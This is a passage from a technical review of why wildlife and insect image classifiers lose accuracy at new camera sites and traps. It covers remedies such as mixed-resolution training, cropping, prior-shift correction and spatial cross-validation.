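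The scores above come from networks that had practised on deliberately degraded photographs. Jain and colleagues reasoned that a network trained on sharp photographs would learn to use fine details that are invisible in a small trap crop. They called their remedy mixed-resolution training. A training photograph goes through these steps:

1. The program loads the photograph, whose shorter side is 450 pixels.
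2. It shrinks the photograph to 64 pixels a side with a probability of one in four, or to 32 pixels with a probability of one in four. Otherwise it leaves the photograph as it is.
3. It cuts out a random part, sometimes flips it left to right, and applies two random distortions, such as a rotation or a change of colour.
4. It resizes the result to 128 by 128 pixels, the size that the network takes in. Enlarging a shrunken photograph does not bring back the lost detail, so about half of the pictures arrive blurred.
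5. The network adjusts its weights to give the right species name to the blurred pictures as well as the sharp ones.

To lower its training error, the network must also use features that survive the blurring, such as overall shape and broad bands of colour. At the traps, the program adds black borders to make each crop square, then resizes it to 128 by 128 pixels.

The team trained ResNet50 on the north-eastern American species in five ways to find out how much each part helped. "Random distortions" here means the random cutting and the two distortions in step 3.

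| Input size in pixels | Random distortions | Mixed resolution | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on trap images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | No | No | 89.18% | 51.46% |
| 128 | Yes | No | 89.71% | 67.88% |
| 128 | No | Yes | 87.41% | 58.41% |
| 128 | Yes | Yes | 89.39% | 71.86% |
| 224 | Yes | Yes | 92.97% | 68.41% |

The first and fourth rows have almost the same accuracy on photographs but differ by 20 points on trap images. Mixed resolution raised accuracy on trap images by 7 points when used alone and by 4 points when combined with the random distortions. It slightly lowered accuracy on photographs in both cases, so a developer who tested only on photographs would have seen no reason to use it.

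In the last row, giving the network a larger, sharper input removed about a third of its errors on photographs but lowered its score on trap images by 3.5 points. Each figure is an average of three runs, which typically varied by about a point, so the drop on trap images is probably real, though small. A likely reason is that the larger input let the network rely more on detail that trap crops lack. A developer choosing among the five versions by photograph score would have picked this one, which was only second best on trap images.

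The random changes required no extra labelling and reduced the gap between photographs and traps from 37.7 points to 17.5. The team compared the five versions on the same trap images it used for the final scores. If it used that comparison to choose its settings, the 71.86% is slightly higher than the score to expect on new traps.

### Large pretrained models and a few trap images

Gardiner, Mougeot and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Domain Gaps for Fine-Grained Moth Classification*, tested two other remedies: a much larger pretrained model and a small number of labelled trap images. They used 110 trap images for each of 101 Danish moth species and kept ten per species for testing. The images came from 12 AMI trap systems that ran in three regions of Denmark between 2022 and 2024.

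The large model was BioCLIP 2, which has 304 million weights and learned from 214 million images of living things, mostly from GBIF. Gardiner and colleagues trained only a simple final layer that converts the model's output into one of the 101 names. They compared it with ConvNeXt-tiny, a network of 28 million weights that could run on a modest computer, perhaps inside the trap. With no trap images in training, ConvNeXt-tiny fell from 88.1% on photographs to 59.4% on trap images, and BioCLIP 2 fell from 97.6% to 88.3%.

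BioCLIP 2 lost far fewer points than the small network, and it did as well on trap images as the small network did on photographs. Its accuracy still fell 9.3 points, from 97.6% on photographs to 88.3% on trap images, so its error rate grew almost fivefold. The true loss may be smaller, because the 214 million images used to train BioCLIP 2 could have included some of the GBIF test photographs and raised its score on them.

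Size and general pretraining don't guarantee such a result. In the master's thesis *Adapting DINOv2 Embeddings for Fine-Grained Species Classification and Novelty Detection*, which used the AMI collection, Leick (2026) trained a classifier on the output of the small version of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. Its accuracy on 91 moth species, averaged with each species counted equally, was above 94% on photographs and below 45% on trap images. The species and traps differed from the Danish ones, so the two studies don't show which property of BioCLIP 2 explains its result. Its pretraining on images of organisms is a plausible explanation.

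Leick also tried to detect moths that belonged to none of the 91 species. The detector was scored on the probability that it gives a moth of an unknown species a higher novelty score than a moth of a known one. Guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.65 on photographs and 0.53 on trap images, so it was barely better than guessing in traps, where unlisted species are most likely to appear.

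Gardiner and colleagues then added trap images to the training set in steps. The percentages in the table are the trap images' share of the whole training set; the rest of the set was GBIF photographs. The fourth column shows results for a small network that was also trained to reproduce BioCLIP 2's internal representation of each image, a technique called knowledge distillation.

| Trap images in training | Trap images per species | ConvNeXt-tiny | ConvNeXt-tiny with distillation | BioCLIP 2 |
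|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4% | 64.7% | 88.3% |
| 1% (187 images) | About 2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 87.4% |
| 5% (997 images) | About 10 | 72.8% | 79.4% | 89.4% |
| 10% (2,063 images) | About 20 | 77.7% | 81.0% | 91.5% |
| 50% (10,100 images) | 100 | 85.4% | 89.4% | 91.6% |

Two trap images per species made no clear difference, but ten reduced the small network's errors by a third. The same ten improved BioCLIP 2's result by about one point, which could be due to chance in a test of 1,010 images. Gardiner and colleagues therefore advise projects that can run BioCLIP 2 to save their scarce expert labels for measuring accuracy.

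Labeling ten images per species requires about 1,000 labels for 101 common moths, but would require 25,000 for a regional list of 2,500 species. Many of the rare species might not visit the traps ten times in a season. The study could not test those species because it included only moths with at least 110 trap images.

Repeated photographs of one moth could have ended up in both the training and test sets. To reduce this risk, Gardiner and colleagues used a standard network to convert every trap image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar numbers. For each species, they grouped the images by similarity, put the groups in random order, and filled the test set starting with the first group. The remaining images were available for training. As a result, most near-copies ended up in the same set.

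The separation was probably incomplete. Gardiner and colleagues' formula for the number of groups gives about ten groups of about eleven images for each species. A test set of ten images will then often end partway through a group, leaving the rest of that group in the training pool. This could raise the scores in the lower rows of the table but not in the top row, where the training set had no trap images.

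A more important limit is that the added trap images came from the same 12 traps as the test images. The gain from 59.4% to 72.8% therefore comes partly from what the network learned about trap images in general and partly from what it learned about those particular lamps, boards and cameras. It might be smaller at a new trap.

### Mosquitoes, ants and a mountainside in Panama

Accuracy falls in the field for mosquitoes as well as moths. Ong, Ab Majid and colleagues (2024), in *Application of computer vision and deep learning models*, used 4,880 images of three mosquito species to build an identification app for northern Borneo. On the test set, the app labelled at least 97% of the images correctly, with 96% precision and 97% recall. In the field, against varied backgrounds, its accuracy was 76%. The error rate therefore grew about eightfold, so accuracy can drop a lot even when a classifier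 has only three species to tell apart.

A later paper, *Trap colour strongly affects the ability of deep learning models* (Ong and Høye, 2024), gives the test-set result as 97% precision, but the comparison with field accuracy is more direct than that suggests. The paper also repeats the team's suspicion that the backgrounds were to blame, which Ong and Høye then examined using beetles on sticky traps of different colours.

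A new imaging device alone does not necessarily reduce performance. In *Potentials and limitations in the application of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), four people photographed the same 86 mosquito wings on two devices, only one of which had supplied training images. The models averaged 96.4% on the familiar device and 95.9% on the new one, a difference well within the margin of error. This experiment isolates the effect of the device much better than the moth comparisons do, because the specimens stayed the same. The task is also much easier, because photographs of single wings vary little in pose or background.

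Classifiers can lose accuracy on images from new sources even when no traps are involved. *AntID_APP* (2026), which describes an app for identifying the ants of Taiwan, reports a mean average precision of 0.936 on test photographs from iNaturalist, the website that also supplied the training images. On 1,458 images from Google Images, Flickr and the developers' own field photography, the score was 0.811. Photographs from one popular website evidently share enough of a style for a model to depend on it.

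Papers continue to report high scores under controlled conditions. *Intelligent classification of medically and veterinary important mosquito vectors* (November 2026) reports more than 99.5% accuracy for a mosquito model tested on images that all had the same expert-adjusted lighting. The model's developers warn that accuracy may be lower in the field, and recommend keeping the camera distance within 10 centimetres and the illumination within 20% of the original set-up.

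Mahfoud and colleagues trained the German insect classifier from July 2026 on videos from four grassland sites. It was between 82% and 99% accurate at the five levels of its classification, counting only answers above a confidence threshold at every level except the coarsest. The team did not test it on a site left out of training, and it cautions that the good result for one family of flies may not carry over to other sites, seasons or lighting. The AMI and Danish studies did not compare accuracy at held-out sites either, so none of the three shows how much accuracy an insect classifier trained on trap images loses at a new trap.

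*Simultaneous Automated Insect Monitoring Across a Remote Tropical Elevation Gradient With Mothbox* (Szczygieł, Quitmeyer and colleagues, 2026) analysed three nights of images from 17 light traps on a mountain ridge in Panama, between 119 and 1,534 metres above sea level. The software only had to name each insect's order, a coarse category such as beetles or flies, and it was right for 61% of 64,352 insects. Excluding the 3,745 insects whose order the human checkers couldn't tell raises this only to about 65%. The software also wrongly marked about 17,400 things as animals, including splotches and insect parts. There is no score from familiar traps for comparison, and the 61% pools all 17 traps, so it doesn't show how accuracy varied along the ridge.

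People then used software that grouped similar images to correct every order-level label in about 30 hours, or little more than a second per image. Identifying species was much harder. The team distinguished 142 beetle species in the images, but a general entomologist could readily name only 15 of them.

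## What causes the loss

A new site changes the light, camera angle, background and mix of species at once, as *WILDS* notes. An ordinary new-site test measures their combined effect, so researchers who want to separate the causes have to change one and hold the others as steady as they can.

### Reliance on backgrounds

If most of the coyote pictures in a training set come from a camera in one dry gully, a network can lower its training error by treating the gully as a sign of coyotes. The rule keeps working on new pictures from that camera but fails elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers call this a spurious correlation, which *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) defines as a link between background and label that holds in the training data but isn't causal.

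*Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (Vyskočil and Picek, 2024) measured the effect by training three networks separately on each of three forms of the Caltech pictures. The first form was the whole picture, shrunk to the network's input size. The second was a square crop around the animal, which MegaDetector had located. The third was the same crop with its background deleted by Segment Anything, a general program for tracing outlines. Each cell of the table gives accuracy at familiar sites, then at a new one.

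| Network | Whole picture | Crop | Crop without background |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 84.4% → 54.4% | 89.6% → 75.2% | 87.3% → 70.8% |
| BEiTV2 | 85.9% → 53.0% | 90.1% → 75.0% | 89.2% → 75.5% |
| EfficientViT-L3 | 83.5% → 60.4% | 87.2% → 76.9% | 85.5% → 74.2% |

Accuracy was lower at the new site than at familiar ones, by an average of 29 points for whole pictures and 13 for crops. Cropping raised accuracy by about 4 points at familiar sites and 20 at the new one, as expected if scenery causes much of the loss. The original Caltech experiment gave weaker evidence for this, because cropping removed about half the errors at both familiar and new sites.

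The new-site figures all come from a single camera, because Vyskočil and Picek made this comparison on the validation pictures and Beery and colleagues had set aside only one new site for validation. The drop might be quite different at another camera.

Cropping also enlarges the animal, so the extra detail could explain the gain. An animal that fills a tenth of a picture's width is about 22 pixels wide once the picture has shrunk to 224 pixels across. *Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (2026) tested this explanation by giving networks whole pictures with 16 times as many pixels. Two of the three networks improved modestly, but crops still did better than whole pictures at either size. The task was to spot signs of disease, not to name species, but the result makes it unlikely that detail alone explains the benefit of cropping.

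Deleting the rest of the background did not help further. The average drop was 14 points, about the same as for ordinary crops, and accuracy was usually a little lower. Either the strip of ground around a cropped animal does little harm, or mistakes in the outlines cancelled the benefit of removing it. Segment Anything, which drew the outlines, often failed on infrared pictures and small animals, so we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

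Training a model on backgrounds alone is a more direct way to find out what they reveal. For *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset*, Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues (2025) assembled 5,070 pairs of 15-second videos from 389 camera sites in six African countries. One video in each pair shows a chimpanzee, and the other shows the same place without one. The team labelled each empty video with the behaviour in its paired chimpanzee video, trained models to recognise behaviour from the empty videos, and then tested them on videos with chimpanzees. These models scored at least 65% as high as models trained on the chimpanzee videos, even at new sites.

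That percentage overstates how informative the backgrounds were. Guessing from the frequency of each behaviour, without using the videos, scored 14.9 at new sites. One of the networks scored 21.4 there after training on empty videos and 30.9 after training on videos of chimpanzees, so the backgrounds alone accounted for about 40% of its advantage over guessing.

Some of that information also holds at new sites, since chimpanzees climb where there are trees and feed at termite mounds wherever they live. When Brookes and colleagues combined features from the chimpanzee video and the empty one, the same network's new-site score rose from 30.9 to 39.2. A training method that subtracted the background's features raised it only to 36.3. Behaviour probably depends on place more than a species' appearance does, but the result is still a reason not to treat all background information as harmful, because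 the damage comes from links between background and label that hold only at the training sites.

### Pasting animals onto other backgrounds

Mesnage, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Copy‐Paste Augmentation Improves Automatic Species Identification in Camera Trap Images*, tried to break those links with artificial training pictures. They cut animals out of Serengeti photographs, changed their size and angle slightly, and pasted them onto empty scenes. They then trained a model to detect animals and name their species, using 500 real pictures per species, with and without 500 artificial ones. They did this ten times, each time holding out a random fifth of the sites.

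The artificial pictures raised mean average precision at the held-out sites by 0.016, which the team reports as a relative gain of 8%, plus or minus 2%. This implies a starting score of only about 0.2. Scores fell substantially for eight kinds of animal, including elephants and hippopotamuses. In a separate experiment with very few real pictures, pasting helped when there were one or two per species but seemed to hurt when there were four or eight.

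The empty scenes came from the held-out sites. A project could do the same, because its cameras produce plenty of empty pictures, but it would be fitting the model to backgrounds the project already has. The experiment doesn't show that pasting stops a model from relying on backgrounds in general. Mesnage and colleagues also had no comparison set with animals pasted onto backgrounds from the training sites, so part of the small gain may come from having twice as many pictures.

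### Beetles on coloured traps

Researchers cannot photograph the same wild animals in front of several backgrounds, but they can easily do this with dead insects. To follow up the suspicion that backgrounds had misled the Borneo mosquito app, Ong and Høye bred red flour beetles and rice weevils in a laboratory, killed them, and placed them on yellow, blue, white and transparent sticky traps. They photographed about 300 specimens of each species in a lit box with a single-lens reflex camera, a webcam and a phone.

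The best network, trained and tested on transparent traps, had an F1 of 0.95. On the other colours its F1 was at least 0.85, so changing the colour behind the beetles lowered it by up to 0.10. Networks trained on yellow or blue traps transferred less well. Maps of the image regions that influenced the answer suggest this is because the network separated beetle from background more cleanly on the transparent traps.

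The camera also mattered. Networks trained on pictures from the reflex camera did poorly on pictures from the webcam and phone, even though the program reduced every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. Training on sharper pictures therefore did not help when the networks had to classify worse ones.

These scores come from an easy task. The two species have different shapes (the weevil has a long snout), and guessing between them would give an F1 of about 0.5. The lighting was constant, and none of the pictures came from the field. The loss of 0.10 shows that background colour alone can cause errors, but it can't be used to estimate the loss in a barn or a greenhouse.

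Transparent traps also attract fewer insects of some kinds. Ong and Høye suggest putting a coloured card behind the transparent sheet to attract these insects, and removing it before photographing the catch.

### A different mix of species

The species a classifier has to name vary a lot from camera to camera. In the collection that Jeon and colleagues studied, one camera recorded 7 categories in about 2,500 pictures and another recorded 17 in about 15,000. Training sets often have species frequencies that match no real place. For instance, *Improving CNN classifiers by estimating test-time priors* (2018) points out that the number of photographs of a plant in an online encyclopedia may have little to do with how common the plant is.

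A network learns these frequencies along with the appearance of each species, and it favours common species when a picture is unclear. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, set out a correction that needs no retraining:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \times \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{train}}(y)}$$

The network's probability for a species combines how common the species was in training with how well the picture fits it. Dividing by the species' training frequency leaves only the fit. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying that by the species' frequency at the new site gives a number proportional to the right probability for that site.

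Suppose 80% of the animals in the training pictures are coyotes and 20% are bobcats, but at the new site 30% are coyotes and 70% are bobcats. The network gives a blurred picture a 70% probability of showing a coyote.

| | Coyote | Bobcat |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in training | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Frequency at the new site | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| New frequency ÷ training frequency | 0.375 | 3.5 |
| Network's probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
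| Probability × ratio | 0.2625 | 1.05 |
| Corrected probability | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The last row divides both products by their sum, 1.3125, so that they add up to one. The top answer changes from coyote to bobcat. A clear picture with a 99% probability of coyote would still be classified as a coyote, at 91%.

A project rarely knows the frequencies at a new site in advance, but it can estimate them from unlabelled pictures:

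1. The program starts with the training frequencies.
2. It corrects the probabilities for every picture, using the current estimate of the new frequencies.
3. It averages the corrected probabilities over all the pictures, which gives a new estimate.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the estimate stops changing.

Sipka and colleagues trained a network on equal numbers of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, then tested it on a set in which some kinds were much more common than others. Adjusting the network's predictions using estimates of how common each kind was in the test set raised accuracy from 58.2% to 82.6%, and using the true frequencies raised it to 88.1%. In a more realistic test with 10,000 plant species, accuracy rose much less, from 37.95% to 41.35%.

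The correction assumes that only the category frequencies change. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) states that the distribution of pictures within each category must stay the same, so bobcats at the new site must look just like bobcats in the training set, including their surroundings. This held for the scene photographs because the uneven selection came from the same collection as the full test set. It seldom holds at a new camera, where the light and background change along with the species.

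When the assumption fails, the correction can make the results worse. If the scenery at the new site causes a network to misclassify many bobcats as coyotes, the estimation method will overestimate how common coyotes are there. The correction then makes other uncertain pictures more likely to be labelled "coyote" as well.

Overconfidence can also make the correction fail. Networks often give probabilities that are too extreme, and developers have to adjust them before applying the correction, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026). If the network had given the blurred picture a 99.9% probability of coyote, the ratios in the table would have lowered it only to 99.1%, and the bobcat would have stayed mislabelled. Developers make the adjustment with labelled pictures, which usually come from familiar sites, so the adjusted probabilities may not be accurate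 at new ones.

A list of local species is a cruder version of the correction. It avoids some of these problems because it only sets the frequency of absent species to zero. SpeciesNet does this by country. In the African test described in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, DeepFaune-SSA labelled 76 pictures of aardvarks "giant pangolin" and 68 of eland "bongo", though neither species appears in the test pictures. Ruling them out would have blocked these 144 wrong answers, about 5% of the model's errors, but its next guess might also have been wrong.

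### Cameras, darkness and missing species

In many of its other frequent mistakes, DeepFaune-SSA confused animals of similar shape, often in infrared pictures taken at night. It labelled 93 impala as common duikers and 90 spotted hyenas as jackals. Infrared pictures lack the coat colours that help distinguish such species. A site where most animals pass at night can therefore give lower accuracy than one where they pass by day, even if the training set includes both sites.

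A new camera hurts some classifiers more than others. Switching from a reflex camera to a webcam hurt the beetle classifiers, but the mosquito-wing classifiers did almost as well on a new device, most likely because the pictures from the two wing-imaging devices were more alike. Developers can prepare a network for poorer pictures by degrading some of the training images, as in the mixed-resolution training of the moth classifiers. Some of these problems also appear when a camera stays in place, because its pictures change over time.

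Neither cropping nor the frequency correction helps with a species missing from the training set, because its name isn't on the classifier's list. Its training frequency is zero, so the correction formula would divide by zero. The classifier can fall back on a broader group, such as a family, but that label can also be wrong. SpeciesNet gave a wrong broader label to 7.8% of the African pictures, for example by assigning antelopes to the deer family.

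### Why detection comes before naming

*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposed dividing the work between a general animal detector, which became MegaDetector, and a separate classifier for each project. Animals have enough in common for one detector to find them almost anywhere, including species not in its training data, but the species a project needs to identify depend on where it works. A project could therefore use the shared detector unchanged and train only a classifier on crops of its own animals, using species labels it already had.

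The detector also saved time by discarding empty pictures. The team ran it on 4.8 million pictures from the Idaho Department of Fish and Game in less than three days, using 16 machines. The project's owner estimated that it spared people from reviewing 80% of the pictures. It worked well on snowy pictures, although its training set contained no camera-trap pictures with snow. It sometimes mistook branches and rocks for animals, but these false detections stayed in the same place from frame to frame, so a simple program could remove most of them.

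Later tests showed a clear gain in naming accuracy. In *To crop or not to crop*, Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024) found that running a detector before the classifier improved macro F1 by around 25% on a very large collection with many rare species, and by a similar amount on two public datasets.

In the African comparison, the two single-stage models correctly named 72% of the animals they found, against about 92% for the two-stage DeepFaune-SSA. Accuracy for one of the single-stage models, YOLOv10x, ranged from 0.488 in Malawian woodland to 0.643 in the Namibian desert, while DeepFaune-SSA stayed between 0.894 and 0.913 in all three habitats. The difference can't be attributed entirely to the two-stage design, because DeepFaune-SSA also started from a large pretrained image model and used a more broadly trained detector.

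The design has drawbacks. On eight processor threads, a rough stand-in for a laptop, DeepFaune-SSA took 3.2 seconds per picture and YOLOv10x took 0.7 seconds. An animal that the detector misses never reaches the classifier. In tests that included empty pictures, Vyskočil and Picek found that treating every picture without a detection as empty lowered accuracy by up to 18.5 points, compared with sending those pictures to a second classifier trained on whole images. Cropping can also remove useful information. People who label a blurred animal often look at the next frame or at the rest of the herd, and *Paying Attention to Other Animal Detections Improves Camera Trap Classification Models* notes that most two-stage systems ignore both.

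### Adding written descriptions

A cropped image still carries the light and colours of its site. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) tried to make classification less dependent on these by adding text, reasoning that a description of an animal's body stays accurate in any landscape.

WildIng converts a MegaDetector crop into a list of numbers. LLaVA, a model that can describe images, writes a description of the crop, which WildIng converts into a list of the same length. ChatGPT supplies several short descriptions of each species, which WildIng converts and averages. WildIng then measures how closely the crop and its description each match every species, gives the two measurements equal weight, and chooses the best match. Training adjusts only a small network that processes the descriptions of the crops. Because species enter the system as text, a user can add one without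 any pictures of it.

WildIng, trained on pictures from the Serengeti, was 50.1% accurate on Caltech pictures from the sites that had supplied the original Caltech training set and 40.0% accurate on those from the held-out sites. Both groups of sites were new to WildIng. A version with more trainable weights was 90.7% accurate on new pictures from the Serengeti. The two collections contain mostly different animals, so the drop in accuracy from the Serengeti to Caltech reflects a change of species as well as a change of region.

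The benefit of the text was uneven. WildCLIP-LwF, an earlier model trained on the same Serengeti pictures, scored 43.7% and 40.2% on the two groups of sites, so WildIng was clearly better on one and about equal on the other. Results also depended heavily on which language model wrote the species descriptions. When Santamaria and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's descriptions with ones from three other language models, accuracy at the held-out sites fell to between 20% and 23%. The study used GPT-3.5 and an early version of LLaVA, both several generations old by 2026, so newer models might give better results.

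Training in one region can even reduce accuracy in another. CLIP, a general model that matches pictures with text, was 34.7% accurate at the held-out Caltech sites without further training. Adding a small trainable part and training it on the Serengeti pictures reduced accuracy at the Caltech sites to 16.2%. Models trained on the Caltech pictures did far better at the held-out sites than any trained on pictures from Africa, with WildIng reaching 75.8% and WildCLIP 84.5%.

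### The loss that remains

Even when images were cropped to the animal, the original Caltech classifier lost 11 points at new sites, and the three later networks lost about 13. Some of this loss may not be due to unfamiliarity. CLIP, which had no training on the Caltech cameras, was 39.1% accurate at the sites treated as familiar and 34.7% at the held-out ones. WildIng, trained only on images from the Serengeti, had a gap of 10 points. All the sites were equally new to these two models, so the held-out ones probably had harder pictures or a harder mix of species.

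A gap of 5 or 10 points at such low accuracy can't simply be subtracted from a gap of 11 points at much higher accuracy. A fairer check would train a second classifier on some pictures from the held-out sites, then test both classifiers on the remaining pictures from those sites. The difference between their scores would measure the accuracy lost because the sites are unfamiliar, separately from any lost because they are difficult.

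None of these cropping experiments also corrected for the species mix, so we can't tell from them how much loss would remain with both corrections. The remaining loss could come from the ground still visible in the crops, from the light or camera angle, or from animals that differ in age or coat from those in the training pictures.

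## Testing on held-out sites, regions and distances

Testing on new images from the training cameras doesn't reveal these problems, because those images have the same scenery, light and species mix as the training set. Ecologists therefore now hold out whole cameras, whole regions, or everything within a set distance of each test point, depending on the study. They still disagree about how far apart the training and test data should be.

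### Holding out cameras and regions

The simplest change is the new-site test, which holds out every image from some of the cameras. The validation images also need to come from sites not used in training, because a developer who compares versions of a classifier on familiar sites may choose one that relies heavily on backgrounds. For DeepFaune-SSA, the African classifier in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, Fergus put each site into only one of the training, validation and test sets.

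A single split can give a misleading score if the test cameras happen to be unusually easy or hard. K-fold cross-validation by site reduces this risk by testing at every camera in turn:

1. The developer divides the cameras at random into *k* groups, often five or ten.
2. The developer trains a classifier on the images from all but one group, and tests it on the group left out.
3. The developer repeats the second step until every group has been the test group once.
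4. The average of the *k* scores is the estimate, and their spread shows how much it depends on the choice of cameras.

The Canadian study did this with five groups. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so a single split could easily have given a figure five points too high or too low.

Cameras in one region share vegetation, seasons and species, and are often the same model. To find out how a classifier will do in a new region, a developer can leave out one region at a time, train on the others and test on the one left out. But most collections cover only a few regions. With four regions, the test gives only four scores, and the score for a fifth region could easily fall outside their range.

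| Where the test images come from | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| A random share of all images | Accuracy on more images from the same cameras (too high if bursts are split up) |
| Cameras left out of training, in the training regions | Accuracy at a new camera in those regions |
| A region left out of training | Accuracy in a new region |

In describing the 2019 iWildCam contest, Beery and colleagues noted that developers of most earlier systems had trained and tested them at the same cameras. The organisers of these public competitions split the data by camera location every year from 2018 to 2021, so that entrants could not do well by fitting their models to one set of backgrounds. For the 2021 contest, Beery and colleagues supplied 203,314 training images from 323 locations and 60,214 test images from 91 others, across 12 countries. Biologists had put several cameras at some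 locations, but these shared a location number, so none of them were divided between the training and test sets.

The 2019 contest held out a whole region. The camera-trap training images came from 143 locations in the American Southwest, and the test images came from 100 locations in Idaho. Five of the seven animal categories in Idaho, including moose and wolf, did not occur in the Southwest images, though entrants could also train on amateur photographs and computer-generated scenes. The organisers' own simple classifier was 27.6% accurate, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of a new region from the effect of new species. In 2021 the organisers removed test images of species that were missing from the training set. This made the scores easier to interpret, but they overstate how accurate a classifier would be at a new site with species it wasn't trained to recognise.

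### Blocks and autocorrelation

Holding out one camera is a weak test of a classifier if the training set includes another camera 50 metres away under the same trees. Nearby places tend to resemble each other more than distant ones do. This tendency, called spatial autocorrelation, affects almost everything ecologists measure, from temperature to the number of lizards on an island.

*Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) reviews a general remedy called block cross-validation. A researcher divides the study area into blocks and keeps all the data from a block in the same fold (one of the *k* groups). Blocks can also be stretches of time, herds, individual animals or groups of related species. Random folds may be fair for a model that will only make predictions for the places or animals in its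 training data, but Roberts and colleagues recommend blocks for a model that will be used on new ones.

One of their examples was a statistical model that predicted which habitats 43 female elk with satellite collars in Alberta would use. When the team assigned single position records to folds at random, the model seemed to perform outstandingly. When they kept all of each elk's records in one fold, its performance was clearly lower and varied much more between folds. Performance fell no further when they also put elk with overlapping home ranges in the same fold, so the individual animal was a large enough block in this case.

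To check whether higher error estimates were also more accurate, Roberts and colleagues simulated 100 landscapes and calculated the true error by training a model on each one and testing it on the other 99. Random folds gave estimates that were much too low, while blocks gave estimates much closer to the true error. The blocks had to be considerably larger than the distance over which the model's errors resembled each other, probably because points near the edge of a block still have close neighbours in the training set.

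Large blocks can make the error estimate too high for a model that will be used only within the study area. If the area gets colder towards the north, for example, holding out the northern block removes the coldest places from the training set. The model must then extrapolate, or predict for conditions outside its training range. Roberts and colleagues advise making blocks no larger than necessary and spreading the environmental conditions evenly across the folds.

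### A biomass map of Central Africa

The best-known demonstration of the difference comes from a map model, not an image classifier. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), Ploton, Mortier and colleagues predicted above-ground biomass, the weight of living trees on each hectare of forest. The input for each square kilometre was 36 numbers, nine from satellite images and the rest describing climate, terrain and soil. The reference data came from 11.8 million trees measured in more than 190,000 forest plots in five countries. After quality checks, the team had 28,225 squares with a known biomass.

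They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and tested it in two ways. For the first test, they split the squares into ten random folds. For the second, they grouped the squares into 44 clusters up to 150 km across and left out one cluster at a time. The table gives the explained variance, R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for useless ones.

| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
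|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Spatial clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| No model: always predict the training average | – | 82 |

The model explained more than half of the variation in biomass in the random test, but in the spatial test its predictions were only slightly better than predicting the average biomass everywhere.

The team then measured how performance changed with distance. They tested one square at a time and removed all training squares within a certain radius of it, a method called buffered leave-one-out. With no buffer, R² was 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and to almost zero beyond 100 km. Biomass was autocorrelated up to about 120 km. Removing neighbours can also remove the only training squares with a similar climate, so the team discarded test squares whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training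 squares. Missing climates therefore probably don't explain the drop, although some combinations of conditions could still have been missing from the training data.

Two further checks suggest that the model used the satellite and climate data mainly to locate each square, then copied the biomass of nearby training squares. A second random forest, which received only the coordinates of each square, performed about as well as the first at every distance. And when Ploton and colleagues used the 36 numbers to predict the coordinates, the typical error was only about 25 km. The map model resembles a classifier that treats a dry gully as a sign of coyotes, except that it could still be useful near its training plots.

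The problem also affected a global map of soil nematodes (tiny worms). The map had an R² of 0.86 with random folds, but Ploton and colleagues reached 0.8 on the same data using coordinates alone.

Spatial testing has since become common in this kind of work. *Managed rainforests support higher carbon density and sequestration in the Congo Basin*, a 2026 study of the same forests, tested its biomass models on ten spatial clusters. *Mapping the density of giant trees in the Amazon*, from 2025, reported a typical error of 4.8 trees per square kilometre with ordinary folds and 10.5 with spatial folds.

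### The objection that spatial tests are too pessimistic

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, argued that this approach does not measure a map's accuracy, which is the average over every place on the map. Many of those places may lie close to a training point, so a test that scores only places far from the training data leaves out the part of the map that is easier to predict.

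The same objection applies to camera traps. Suppose a project expects 80% of next year's images to come from its existing cameras and 20% from new ones. With the Caltech accuracies for cropped animals, 91.9% at familiar sites and 80.4% at new ones, its expected accuracy is 0.8 × 91.9 + 0.2 × 80.4, or 89.6%. The new-site score alone would be about nine points too low for this project, though it would be right for a project that used only new cameras.

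Wadoux and colleagues recommend a probability sample, in which every place on the map has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Researchers visit the selected places, measure the true values and compare them with the map. The sample's average error is an unbiased estimate of the map's average error, however strong the autocorrelation. Some test points will fall next to training points, but only in about the same proportion as places on the whole map do.

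The team compared the methods by treating an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate any model's real error. They chose 500 squares from the map, trained a random forest on them, and estimated its error in several ways. They repeated this 500 times for each way of choosing the squares.

| Training squares | Random folds | Spatial methods | Separate random sample |
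|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly or at random | Nearly unbiased | Error too high | Unbiased |
| In clusters | Error too low | Error too high | Unbiased |

The buffered method overestimated the error most. Its buffer had a radius of 350 km in a study area of 928 by 1,642 km, so a single test could remove up to a quarter of the area from training. A smaller buffer would presumably have overestimated the error less, but Wadoux and colleagues object that any choice of radius is subjective.

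Both sides found that random folds are too optimistic when the training data are clustered. The Central African plots were heavily clustered, with large unsampled areas between them, so the objection doesn't make the R² of 0.53 credible. It does mean that 0.14 may be too low for the map as a whole, since some of the mapped forest lies close to the plots.

A probability sample is often impractical because someone would have to reach randomly chosen places in roadless forest, or put cameras there and wait for animals. The debate since 2021 has mostly been about the best substitute.

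### Matching the test to the planned use

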